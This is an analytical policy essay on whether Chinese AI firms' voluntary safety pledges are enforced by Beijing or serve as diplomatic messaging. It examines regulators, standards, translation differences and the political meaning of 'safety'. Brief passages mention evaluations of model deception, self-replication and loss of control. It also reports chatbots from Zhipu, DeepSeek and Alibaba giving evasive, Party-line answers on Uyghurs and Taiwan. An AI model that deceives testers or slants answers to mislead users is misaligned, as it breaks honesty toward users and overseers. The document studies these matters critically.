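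The 2024 Commitments have not yet become binding rules, but it is too early to treat that as evidence that Beijing doesn't stand behind them. Three years passed between the CAC's request to AIIA and the day the recommendation rules took effect. At the same pace, the Commitments would become binding around the end of 2027.

A larger problem is that regulation after a pledge does not show that anyone enforced the pledge, and may suggest that no one did. According to Sheehan, the CAC left much to companies' self-regulation from 2015 to 2019, then became more hands-on, and sometimes uncompromising, until 2022. The 2019 pledges came at the end of the lenient period, and a regulator satisfied with voluntary promises would have had less reason to replace them. At best, the precedent lets a foreign government treat the 2024 Commitments as a forecast of future Chinese law, but it is not evidence that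 Alibaba is red-teaming its models now.

Provisions in a voluntary text can also be dropped when it is turned into something more authoritative. Ng gives an example in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research. In February 2024 TC260, the official committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document suggesting that developers pay attention to long-term risks such as deceptive models, self-replication and help with biological weapons. When the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft, in May, did not specify those risks. They reappeared in September, but in a separate voluntary framework. Even if the 2024 Commitments become law, the promises foreigners care about most may be left out.

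### How CAICT and MIIT can press companies

MIIT might not need a regulation to hold companies to their promises if it and CAICT have enough to offer or withhold. They have several ways of doing this, though the evidence that they work is stronger for some than for others.

CAICT's most regular work is on technical standards. In July 2024 it announced that one of its centres would lead the drafting of a guide to how companies should manage compliance for large models, with criteria such as data quality, privacy and explainability. As Luong and Arnold noted, AIIA has also argued that bodies like itself, rather than private companies, should lead the standardisation of AI chips. A company that stays on good terms with CAICT can help write standards that will also apply to its competitors. But many of these standards are voluntary, so companies can often ignore the ones they dislike.

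CAICT also tests products and issues certificates. It has evaluated AI systems since 2018, and by March 2024 it had tested more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. The certificates cover products as varied as deep learning software and turnstiles with face recognition. By 2020 one certificate was based on the CAC-sponsored committee's requirements for news recommendation. Sheehan found that a certificate indicates where regulation is going and helps a company sell to government buyers, though it does not give the company full legal protection.

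Several experts interviewed for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* likewise said that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score shows customers that the product is good. This gives CAICT influence, because a signatory that needs the certificate to win contracts will prepare for whatever CAICT puts in the test. But that influence comes from the market for certificates and would exist without the 2024 Commitments. It also depends on companies volunteering, and fewer might do so if CAICT embarrassed them, which may be one reason it has been discreet about results.

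ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, gives an example of this discretion. In July 2025 CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which had all signed the 2024 Commitments. It rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Ding noted that most of the results CAICT reports are anonymised, and he mentioned no consequence for the makers of the two high-risk models. For the 2026 round, companies register, CAICT tests their models in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results. The certificates would put much more pressure on companies if CAICT publicly named the models that failed.

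Access to officials is harder to document. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single AI regulation, and AIIA's working groups collect companies' views for white papers. If Tencent was responsible for the adoption of the term "deep synthesis", that shows how valuable it can be to have a say in the process. AIIA could in principle give less weight to the views of members that ignore their pledges. But the largest signatories have other ways to reach officials. According to Singer's own article, Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, so Liang is unlikely to need CAICT to arrange a meeting.

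AIIA has clearly had public money to offer. Luong and Arnold describe national competitions it ran, whose winners received state support. In 2018 a start-up called iDeepWise won one for medical AI. It received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund, worth about $4 million altogether. Some cities go further. Hangzhou limits certain research subsidies to companies that participate in its local technology alliance, and Wuhan reserves some AI investment subsidies for projects that involve an industry alliance. Sums like these could decide whether a start-up survives, but they would make little difference to Tencent or Huawei.

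Government purchasing probably matters more to large companies. The evidence is indirect, mainly Sheehan's remark that certificates help companies sell to government buyers. That does not establish that officials would cancel a contract because a company skipped its red-teaming.

The state owns two of the signatories, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, and the central government can replace the leaders of the groups they belong to. Foreigners therefore have better grounds for expecting these two to do what the government asks than for expecting it of a private start-up, although Luong and Arnold caution that state-owned enterprises do not follow every order from above. However, neither company is among the developers whose models worry foreign governments most.

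Nearly all of this consists of rewards, which matter more to small companies than to large ones. It gives CAICT a good chance of getting signatories to appoint a safety team or submit a model for testing, but it would be much less effective if the ministry wanted Alibaba to delay an important release.

### Divided authority

The best argument against the view that Beijing stands behind the pledges is that their organisers cannot compel companies to keep them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the planned AI safety talks between the United States and China, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The bodies that know most about testing models often lack regulatory or political power, while the powerful agencies lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models.

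The CAC controls online content, algorithms and much of data policy, while MIIT handles industrial policy and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, deals with investment and infrastructure, and the public security and state security ministries have powers over cybercrime and espionage. Each has some claim to authority over frontier AI. According to the Asia Society, Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI's risks, and technical institutions such as CAICT can test models but have little authority over what happens afterwards.

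The Asia Society finds the same gap in Washington, where the government's main model-testing centre works through voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. Its analysis concerns diplomacy and does not directly address the 2024 Commitments, but the same problem could easily arise with them. If CAICT found that a signatory had released a dangerous model without testing it, CAICT could tell MIIT, which might then have to persuade the CAC or a more senior official that the matter deserved attention.

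Sheehan's 2026 guide supports this account, labelling the CAC "The Regulator", the NDRC "The Coordinator" and MIIT "Tech Support". The CAC runs the system under which companies must register models and have them tested before deployment. For most of the past five years it used that system mainly to control political content, but in the last two it has started to look at other risks, including cyberattacks and problems with AI agents. The CAC also has more direct access to China's top leaders, because it serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi once chaired and that Cai Qi, his chief of staff, now chairs.

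Sheehan was told that CnAISDA, in whose name CAICT and others launched the 2025 Framework, comes under the NDRC. If so, the Framework has the support of a second powerful agency, which strengthens the case that Beijing stands behind the pledges. But two agencies would also share responsibility for the pledges, and neither runs the mandatory tests. The NDRC's role in coordinating AI policy is not public, and Sheehan could not establish how well that coordination works.

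In January 2022 the Carnegie Endowment was already describing CAICT's work as a second approach to AI governance, distinct from the CAC's rules. Since then the CAC has developed its own channel for voluntary guidance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC was slow to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, but has kept its influence through the safety framework that TC260 publishes. The second version, from September 2025, has more than 30 measures for developers, deployers and users, and calls for stronger industry self-regulation.

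The CAC manages its own industry association, the China Cyberspace Security Association, which has a working group on safety evaluations led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names eight technology companies in the group: Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba's cloud business, China Telecom, SenseTime and 360. All of them, or close affiliates, signed the 2024 Commitments. The CAC could therefore collect safety promises from these companies without AIIA's help. The same company may thus face two sets of voluntary expectations, and when they conflict it would be sensible to satisfy the CAC, because it can refuse the company's filing.

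Red-teaming is one of the central promises, but China's regulation of frontier AI does not require it regularly, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. The regulation depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and promptly reporting problems to the government. Signatories that promised to red-team every release therefore went beyond their legal duties. That makes the promise more valuable, but it also means that nobody can enforce it simply by applying existing law.

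### Pressure without legal power

Those who think Beijing stands behind the pledges can reply that Chinese officials have rarely needed a specific law to make a technology company change course. ByteDance experienced this before any rules on recommendation algorithms existed. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that its news app, Toutiao, was a neutral platform that did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, rebutted him within the month, without naming the app. In September 2017 the newspaper's website ran three critical articles on consecutive days.

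Sheehan recounts that officials then intervened directly. The CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017 and lectured them about vulgar content and about running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the Party's narratives. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. Zhang apologised publicly. The recommendation rules took effect almost four years later.

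ByteDance's cloud arm later signed the 2024 Commitments. So did Ant Group, which lost its planned stock market listing in late 2020 after a defiant speech by its founder, Jack Ma. Executives at both companies know how much official displeasure can hurt a business, so they might well keep a promise to a ministry's think tank even if no law requires it.

Vague wording need not stop companies from acting either. The recommendation rules only require delivery platforms to protect workers' rights and improve their algorithms, but the companies responded once they believed the government was serious. An engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan, one of the two dominant companies, stated in its public filing that its system calculates four delivery times and picks the longest. It is unclear how much the changes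 achieved, since anecdotal evidence suggests that riders' jobs are still gruelling.

The rules that Creemers and Webster translated also allow the telecommunications authorities (MIIT and its local counterparts), among others, to issue warnings and fines. Article 5 encourages industry organisations to "supervise and guide" companies and to build systems of self-discipline. That covers a body like AIIA, though the article gives it no power to punish its members.

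These examples show that informal pressure works when the right agency applies it to something the leadership cares about. The CAC and the broadcasting regulator disciplined ByteDance, and the issue was control over what Chinese people read. In the delivery case, a viral article had caused a public outcry, and the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for better algorithms before the CAC published its draft. Neither case involved a broken pledge. The claim that Beijing stands behind the pledges needs an example in which AIIA, CAICT or MIIT punished a company for breaking a voluntary safety promise. Neither AIIA's 2019 draft nor the 2024 Commitments sets out a procedure for doing so, so any punishment would depend entirely on officials choosing to act.

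Beijing has an easier way to put its authority behind the promises. Developers must already assess their models' safety when they file them with the CAC. Ng pointed out that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, for instance, they could require developers to cover that risk in the same assessment. They could also ask for the red-teaming results that signatories of the 2024 Commitments have promised to produce. The Asia Society describes the CAC's filing system as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services, so a company that had skipped the tests would risk delaying its product. MIIT and CAICT could advise on what the tests should contain, but the CAC would decide whether to require them.

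## The case that the pledges are diplomatic messaging

CAICT and AIIA cannot force Alibaba to delay a release, so they may have had other aims for the pledges. According to the messaging interpretation, their main aim was to improve China's image abroad. Much of the evidence for this is in small details, such as a phrase that differs between the Chinese and English texts.

### Whose trust the companies want

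CAICT published the 2025 Framework in Chinese and English, paragraph by paragraph, in its account of the launch, which the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reposted. In the English preamble, self-discipline is a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community". The Chinese version has 社会信任 (*shehui xinren*), the trust of society, which a Chinese reader would normally take to mean the trust of the public at home. The next clause invites supervision by "all sectors of society" (社会各界) in Chinese, but by "all stakeholders" in English.

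The seventh promise also differs between the Chinese and English versions. In Chinese, the members of CnAISDA undertake to help close the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟), in a sentence about popular science and skills training. That could easily mean a divide affecting older people in the Chinese countryside. The English version adds the word "global" before "intelligence divide".

A hurried translator might have caused both differences, but the wording of the 2024 Commitments makes this less likely for the phrase about trust. The English version that the China AI Industry Alliance published in 2024 calls self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community". Someone reworded that sentence for 2025, changing "global" to "international" among other edits, and kept the foreign audience, though they may only have been polishing the English. The 2024 Chinese preamble probably also referred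 to society, but this is inferred from the later text, since the two English preambles match almost sentence for sentence.

The promises themselves differ much less. In the English version, companies test their models "rigorously", a word with no equivalent in the Chinese. The Chinese is firmer on transparency, because companies "publicly disclose" (公开披露) a model's capabilities and limits, while in English they "provide clear information". That weaker English wording makes it unlikely that the drafters wanted to offer foreigners a stronger pledge than the one they made at home. They seem to have adapted the stated purpose for foreigners and kept the obligations roughly the same. So foreigners were one of the intended audiences, though not necessarily the main one.

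CnAISDA's founding statement has a more significant discrepancy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints both versions of the statement, which CnAISDA presented at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes only early warning (预警) about such systems and has no word for thresholds. Thresholds are central to the Seoul Commitments, so foreign specialists would notice the word. However, both versions call for scientific consensus on red lines, and the Chinese may be a looser rendering of the same idea.

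CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be an effort to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

### The launch in Shanghai

The World AI Conference, where CAICT released the 2025 Framework, is a large part of China's AI diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang opened the July 2025 conference and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The organisers also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and China held a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to Concordia AI. The guests at CnAISDA's session included four winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Patterson and Andrew Yao, the only one of the four who works in China.

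In its account of the session, CAICT dwelt on how the pledges looked to others. It said the additions to the 2025 Framework showed Chinese industry's "firm determination and open attitude" towards working with the rest of the world. It reported that foreign peers at the conference had highly praised China's efforts to get leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments, but it didn't name or quote any of them. It ended by promising to contribute "Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength" to global AI safety governance, a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy. CAICT mentioned the "results" of the commitments but didn't describe any tests or changes at any company.

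The account is in Chinese, which makes it weaker evidence for the messaging reading than it first appears. The foreign guests were unlikely to read it. Its readers were probably officials, companies and other Chinese institutions, and foreign praise would have helped CAICT's standing with them. So the publicity may have been for MIIT as much as for anyone abroad. Four days after the launch, IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, ran a version of CAICT's release that kept the sentence about Chinese wisdom but lacked the one about foreign praise. An editor may simply have considered the praise unnecessary.

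The setting alone is weak evidence that the pledges are diplomatic messaging. Britain and South Korea also announced the Seoul Commitments at a summit, and a government that took safety seriously would still want important people at the launch. This was also the first time one of the conference's main forums or plenaries had focused explicitly on AI safety, which may indicate that the subject had gained some standing in Beijing. The lack of visible company signatures on the text, which CAICT and its partners released at a session with eminent foreign scientists, is stronger evidence, because signatures would have mattered more than the audience if the purpose had been to bind the companies more tightly.

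### An institute built for foreign counterparts

In mid-2025, after dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University, and its website was only in English. Britain's AI safety institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, but CnAISDA itself did not seem set up to do so. The researchers concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI, especially with other countries' safety institutes.

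CAICT and others launched the 2025 Framework in the name of an organisation that has no testers. That organisation can't check whether DeepSeek keeps its promises, though CAICT could do so separately.

The same research also complicates the view that the pledges are messaging, because the people who built CnAISDA appear to be genuinely worried. Yao told an audience in Shanghai in 2024 that humans would certainly "be eliminated" by powerful AI if they did nothing. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. People like these had wanted a Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes since late 2023, and Beijing's wish to take part in global discussions gave them a chance to create one. The government may support CnAISDA for diplomatic reasons even if its members joined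 for different ones, and those members may later influence policy.

Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, based on how seriously the top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed. Li argued that AI should always remain under human control, but his main messages closely resembled those of his speech the year before. CnAISDA got its session and public confirmation of government support. The concrete commitment was the 2025 Framework, though it is unclear who made that commitment.

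There is little sign that CnAISDA has since become a different kind of organisation. Concordia AI called the July session CnAISDA's first major publicised activity since the Paris launch. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT mentioned another CnAISDA event at the same conference, about technical progress and applications. Neither Concordia AI nor CAICT mentioned staff or a budget. If Sheehan is right that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, it has a stronger patron, but that would not in itself give it a testing team.

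Beijing has meanwhile gained a much larger diplomatic platform. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), the members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

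WAICO is an organisation of governments with a strong interest in development, so it does not obviously replace CnAISDA, whose intended counterparts are safety institutes in countries such as Britain. But it does make company pledges less useful as diplomacy. Before July 2026, a pledge signed by DeepSeek and Huawei was one of the few things China could show foreigners who asked about frontier safety, and now it can also point to an international organisation. If CAICT keeps pressing companies to carry out the pledges, that would be some evidence that the pledges are not mainly for show.

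Two recent commentaries describe the wider campaign. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Beijing used to rely on exporting infrastructure and technical standards but now also tries to shape global norms and institutions, partly because Washington has withdrawn from that work. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed new institutions, but the WAICO signing has since made that partly out of date. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), from an Australian security think tank, is harsher, calling Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving" and aimed at catching up in technology while looking responsible.

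Neither commentary discusses the companies' pledges. They make it more plausible that Beijing would use a pledge to improve its image, since it uses so much else for that purpose. But a government can want to look responsible and also want its companies to test their models, so the commentaries cannot establish what this pledge was for.

### How the pledge returned as publicity

Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report describes the pledges in one neutral sentence, which states that 17 Chinese companies made them under AIIA's coordination in December 2024, with an update in 2025. The next sentence covers the Seoul Commitments in much the same tone. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 published separately from the pledges, appears later in a passage on voluntary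 guidance that also covers a guide from Southeast Asian governments.

Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, covered a Washington seminar on the report for China Daily, the state-owned English-language newspaper. Under the subheading "Framework highlighted", Xu wrote that the Chinese framework "was highlighted" for its structured guidance, "alongside" the 17 companies' commitments. Xu does not say who highlighted them. The report did not, since it mentions the two documents in different places and praises neither. A speaker at the seminar may have, but Xu quotes nobody doing so.

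Xu also left out the report's less flattering finding that there is still an "evidence gap" about how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments. A study cited in the report found uneven results for earlier commitments. This applies to Western companies as well. An official Chinese newspaper thus turned a neutral listing into something like an endorsement. The case was fairly mild, however, because the passage is a single sentence in a long article that also repeats the report's warning that developers cannot recall open-weight models (models anyone can download) after release. That warning is awkward for China, whose companies publish many of the best such models.

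The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains a more misleading description. The English-language report comes from the Beijing-based organisation that runs China's annual internet conference in Wuzhen. Staff from CAICT, Huawei and Tencent contributed, as did foreign experts, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme. The report describes joint industry commitments on "safety assessments, capability thresholds, release decisions and risk mitigation", and its footnote cites the Seoul Commitments and AIIA's pledge together. The description fits the Seoul Commitments but not AIIA's pledge, which has no capability thresholds. A reader who did not open both documents would assume that DeepSeek had promised roughly what OpenAI had.

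*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026), another World Internet Conference report, describes AIIA's pledge as focusing on "compliance, transparency, and controllability". This description is fair on transparency but overstates the commitment to controllability, which the companies promised only to study.

Careless summarising could explain both passages. The World Internet Conference is also open about the larger problem. In the report with the faulty footnote, it calls for shared verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments and track them over time. That would be an odd request if its only aim were to persuade foreigners that the commitments were already working.

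Later publicity is also weak evidence of the original motive. China Daily would probably have welcomed a mention of the pledge whether AIIA organised it for show or in earnest. The publicity does show that the pledge now has diplomatic value, and that foreigners should read its text before relying on an English summary.

### Pledges with no foreign audience

Chinese industry bodies regularly organise pledges on subjects that foreigners ignore, which suggests that pledges are not mainly a diplomatic tool. For example, when the China Internet Association released its July 2026 pact on how AI agents handle personal data, it also released one on mini-programs, the small apps that run inside larger ones such as WeChat. Tencent, Ant Group and Baidu also signed the mini-program pact, according to TechNode.

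AIIA published its draft self-discipline pledge in 2019, more than four years before the first AI safety summit, so it was writing pledges before the diplomacy they supposedly serve began. New America listed international engagement among the draft's main themes, so a reference to the outside world in a later AIIA pledge may be partly boilerplate.

CAICT's January 2026 report, written in Chinese for Chinese industry, also suggests that CAICT did not see the 2024 Commitments mainly as diplomacy. The report covers CnAISDA's event in the section on international cooperation, but it puts the Commitments a few pages later, in the section on industry practice, as an example of self-discipline, and discusses how companies had followed them up. However, it describes the 2025 Framework as building consensus on international cooperation as well as on frontier risks, so even CAICT, its sponsor, seems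 to see this second version as more diplomatic than the first.

China's leaders also talk about AI risk when foreigners are not the main audience. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee set the goal of an AI safety supervision system. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take such statements as a sign that regulation may be coming. The statements make it harder to dismiss Chinese interest in AI safety as a show for foreigners. But they concern systems that the state would run, and leaders who wanted those systems could still see voluntary company pledges as useful mainly for messaging abroad.

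These examples weaken the messaging reading but add little support for the backing reading. If self-discipline pacts are routine, CAICT may have organised this one largely because organising pacts is part of its job, with no firm plan to enforce it or impress anyone. But routine does not explain why the English preamble to a domestic pledge includes a request for the global community's trust. The most natural explanation is that whoever included it expected foreigners to read the pledge and hoped to impress them.

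### When a promise made for show still binds

If Beijing wanted the pledges mainly for its reputation, it would have a reason to make sure companies kept them, because a public breach would damage that reputation. Research on audience costs makes the same point about leaders who break public promises. Each favourable mention in China Daily makes a breach slightly more damaging, since a scandal at a signatory would make the earlier publicity look foolish.

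However, a broken pledge embarrasses a government only if people find out, so the government can avoid embarrassment by hiding breaches as well as by preventing them. Some breaches are easier to hide than others. If DeepSeek released a model without documenting its limits, developers around the world would notice within hours of downloading it, but if it skipped red-teaming, probably only its own staff would know. Concern for reputation should therefore make companies fairly reliable about publishing documentation and attending international meetings, but much less reliable about the testing that foreigners care about most.

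No ministry signed either text, so officials could blame the company or CAICT for a breach. That became harder once an official had publicly confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA, and harder again when China became host to WAICO, an international organisation whose stated purposes include safe AI. But an accident caused by a Chinese model would embarrass Beijing in front of WAICO's other members whether or not the developer had signed a pledge. A broken pledge would add only a little to that embarrassment, because the pledges are so vague.

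## Whether "safety" in the pledges means what foreign readers take it to mean

The backing and messaging readings both rest on the assumption that foreigners know what the companies promised. Some critics who accept that the state's support is real doubt that it supports what foreigners mean by "safety", because in Chinese policy the term includes keeping AI from producing politically forbidden content. If they are right, Beijing could enforce the pledges strictly and foreign governments would still gain little that they care about.

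### One Chinese word and two English ones

*Anquan* (安全), the word used in both pledges, roughly means freedom from danger, and the words around it usually show which danger. *Shipin anquan* is food safety, *shuju anquan* is data security, and *zhengzhi anquan*, political security, is above all the security of Communist Party rule. "AI *anquan*" is a newer term, and its meaning is less settled. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, and the Chinese names of both contain *anquan*.

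The official translators of the pledges mostly avoided choosing between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. In the bilingual 2025 Framework that CAICT released, they used "security" alone for data and infrastructure and both words almost everywhere else. In places they translated *anquan zhili*, the governance of AI *anquan*, as "safety, security and governance", which lists governance as a separate item. The English title changed from "Safety" in 2024 to "Security and Safety" in 2025, although the Chinese noun stayed the same.

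Readers can learn very little from whether a pledge's English text says "safety" or "security". In its English text of the 2024 Commitments, the China AI Industry Alliance listed "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots under "security risks", where most Western specialists would have written "safety". English speakers are not consistent either. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

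CAICT's own writing clarifies the term a little more. In a report from December 2024, the month of the pledge, CAICT quoted Xi's call to improve the *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI, which lists *anquan* and controllability separately. In January 2026 CAICT distinguished AI *anquan* from older work on networks and data, saying that the risks are more varied and harder to test for. Neither passage mentions political content, but both are too general to show that *anquan* excludes it.

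### Colville's reply to Singer

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, made the political case in July 2025. He was responding to what he saw as a growing belief in the West that China worries about the same AI risks as everyone else. His examples of this belief included a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Singer's article, which had found a surprising consensus on safeguards among leading developers in both countries.

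Colville's main evidence is a Chinese national standard for generative AI services. He says it requires developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is violations of "core socialist values". He considers this testing to be the red-teaming that the companies promised. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so they knew about it when they signed. He concludes that the pledge's language probably describes "a Party-led initiative that puts political security first".

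A body central to drafting the standard also helped write a set of sample questions sold as a supplement to it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". They also allow academic research or public art to count as terrorism and extremism.

Colville then asked three chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but steered him towards official ones. When asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such thing as a democratisation process there.

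The answers to these few questions confirm that Chinese chatbots follow the Party line, which few foreigners would have disputed. They don't show what a company meant when it promised red-teaming. But Colville reached the DeepSeek model through a third-party provider, which suggests that the developers trained the restriction into the model itself. Foreign users who download such a model may get this kind of "safety" even if they don't want it.

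### What is in the standard

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, confirms most of Colville's account. It was published on 25 April 2025, a month later than he said, and took effect on 1 November. Its own English title uses "security", but CSET's translation mostly uses "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems.

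His count of ten signatories is right if it includes affiliates. The list of drafting organisations includes Baidu, Ant Group, iFlytek, DeepSeek, China Mobile, 01.AI and MiniMax, and businesses belonging to Alibaba, Huawei and 360. A sister company of China Telecom's AI subsidiary also took part. Tencent, ByteDance, Zhipu, SenseTime, Megvii and 4Paradigm are not on the list.

Colville's word "requires" is too strong for the question bank. The main text gives such a bank as an example of a measure that companies may adopt, and the figure of 2,000 comes from an appendix marked "for reference". The firm requirements are that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of all 31 risks, and that developers reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The "T" in the document's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard. However, it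 is meant to support the CAC's filing process, so a company that wants its chatbot approved has good reason to follow the appendix too.

The appendix sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, so readers can work out how much of the question bank has to be political.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
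| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |

That adds up to 1,130, and companies can distribute the other 870 as they like. Questions on core socialist values could therefore make up as little as a fifth of the bank, and they cover violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism. The list includes the promotion of extremism and danger to a person's physical or mental health, although Colville writes that these are not the usual questions about matters such as suicide or radicalisation.

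His claim about priorities is better supported. The same appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords, including at least 200 for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It sets no minimum for the other three groups of risks.

A model can also fail by refusing too much, which Colville doesn't mention. The appendix recommends at least 500 questions that a model should answer, and these have to cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups and history, so a chatbot that refused to discuss politics would do badly. The drafters evidently wanted models to discuss these subjects in acceptable terms, which is more or less what Zhipu's model did when asked about Taiwan.

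The list of 31 risks does not mention loss of control, models that deceive their testers, or help with building weapons. For a foreign government worried about catastrophe, these omissions matter more than the order of the list. Issue 21 of AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, likewise found that China's first national standards in this field covered only current harms and left out emerging frontier risks.

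### From the standard to the pledge

Helping to draft this standard is only weak evidence of what a company means by "safety" elsewhere. The 41 organisations on the list include universities, a phone maker and a property-listings business. Companies join such efforts largely to influence rules they will have to obey, and joining doesn't bind them to one sense of such a common word. CAICT, which wrote the pledge, is not among the 41, although two other institutes under MIIT are.

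*Anquan* has more than one sense even within the standard. Under the same heading, developers have to look for backdoors in their models, audit open-source code, keep backups and let parents limit children's use. Zhang Linghan, a law professor and one of the standard's named drafters, told an interviewer that Chinese frontier AI regulation does not require regular red-teaming, so she presumably doesn't regard the question bank as the kind of red-teaming that frontier developers do.

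Colville is right about the timing, but the standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), appeared on 29 February 2024, ten months before the pledge. Ng found the advice on long-term risks in that document. According to AI Safety in China, the committee's first governance framework, published that September, also covered frontier risks. By the time the companies signed, they had therefore seen the same committee use *anquan* for both censorship and catastrophic risks.

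Some of the promises fit the political meaning of "safety" better than others. The first, on safety teams and "realistic" risk baselines, doesn't specify which risks the team handles, so a content-review department could easily satisfy it. The second includes red-teaming, which could mean testing how a chatbot answers questions about Taiwan. But the drafters told companies to concentrate on reasoning and decision-making and on fields such as healthcare and finance, and they didn't mention values or illegal content.

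The political meaning barely fits the other promises. Encrypting customers' data and running penetration tests have no obvious connection with ideology. A censor would find transparency about a model's limits awkward, because an honest list would have to include the subjects the model avoids. In the sixth promise, the 2024 reference to discrimination overlaps with the standard, but "uncontrollable elements" and the 2025 wording on misuse in high-risk scenarios do not. Colville's reading therefore applies to two of the six or seven promises, but one of those is red-teaming, probably the promise foreign readers value most.

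A more convincing argument for his conclusion starts with the tests for political content that developers already have to run before the CAC will accept their filing. The pledge does not define red-teaming, so a signatory that wanted to do as little as possible could present those tests as fulfilling its promise, and nobody could easily show that it had broken it. This would be true even if everyone at CAICT had been thinking about biological weapons when they drafted the text.

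### Signs of a wider meaning

CAICT has since given *anquan* a broader meaning in its own testing programme. On 10 February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, an overhaul of tests it launched in 2024. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attacks, and the safety of applications. According to Concordia AI, the new version adds frontier risks, namely model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. It also adds tests for agents and for particular sectors, such as energy and transport.

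The organisation that drafted the pledge now uses "safety" to cover deception and loss of control, which is good evidence against a purely political reading. It is weaker evidence of what the word meant in 2024, fourteen months earlier. The older sense is also still in use. ChinAI reported that when CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they classed sensitive material in its reasoning as a new "content security risk".

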